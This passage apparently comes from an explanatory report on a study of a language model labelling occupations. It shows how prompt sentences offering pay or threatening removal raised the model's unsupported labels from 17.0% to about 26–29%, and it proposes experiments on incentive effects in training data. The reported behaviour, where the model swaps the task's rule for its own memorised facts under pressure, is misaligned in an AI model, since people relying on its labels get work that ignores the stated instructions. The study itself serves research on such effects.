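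| Added sentence | Unsupported occupation labels |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| Offers pay for answers other than "cannot determine" | 29.3% |
| Threatens to remove annotators for low accuracy | 25.7% |

Both increases also appeared in a separate set of test cases. Instructions to work quickly had smaller effects, which depended on what the model had to label.

The threat of removal led to more labels that broke the rules, even though it seems like it should encourage accuracy. According to the paper, this happened because the model's memories of well-known people were nearly always correct. Using those memories is a good strategy if "accuracy" means stating true facts, and a company that checked the labels against an encyclopedia would find few errors. But the task was to report only what the text supported.

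These figures describe only the labels and do not show whether a model trained on them would inherit the change. To find out, a developer could randomly assign raters to different pay schemes, give them the same questions, and train one model on each set of labels. The gap between the models should shrink as the developer collects more labels if low pay only made raters careless, but it should remain if a bonus pushed all the raters in one direction. A similar experiment could test models trained on recordings of office work by comparing staff who must meet a quota with colleagues who do the same job without one.
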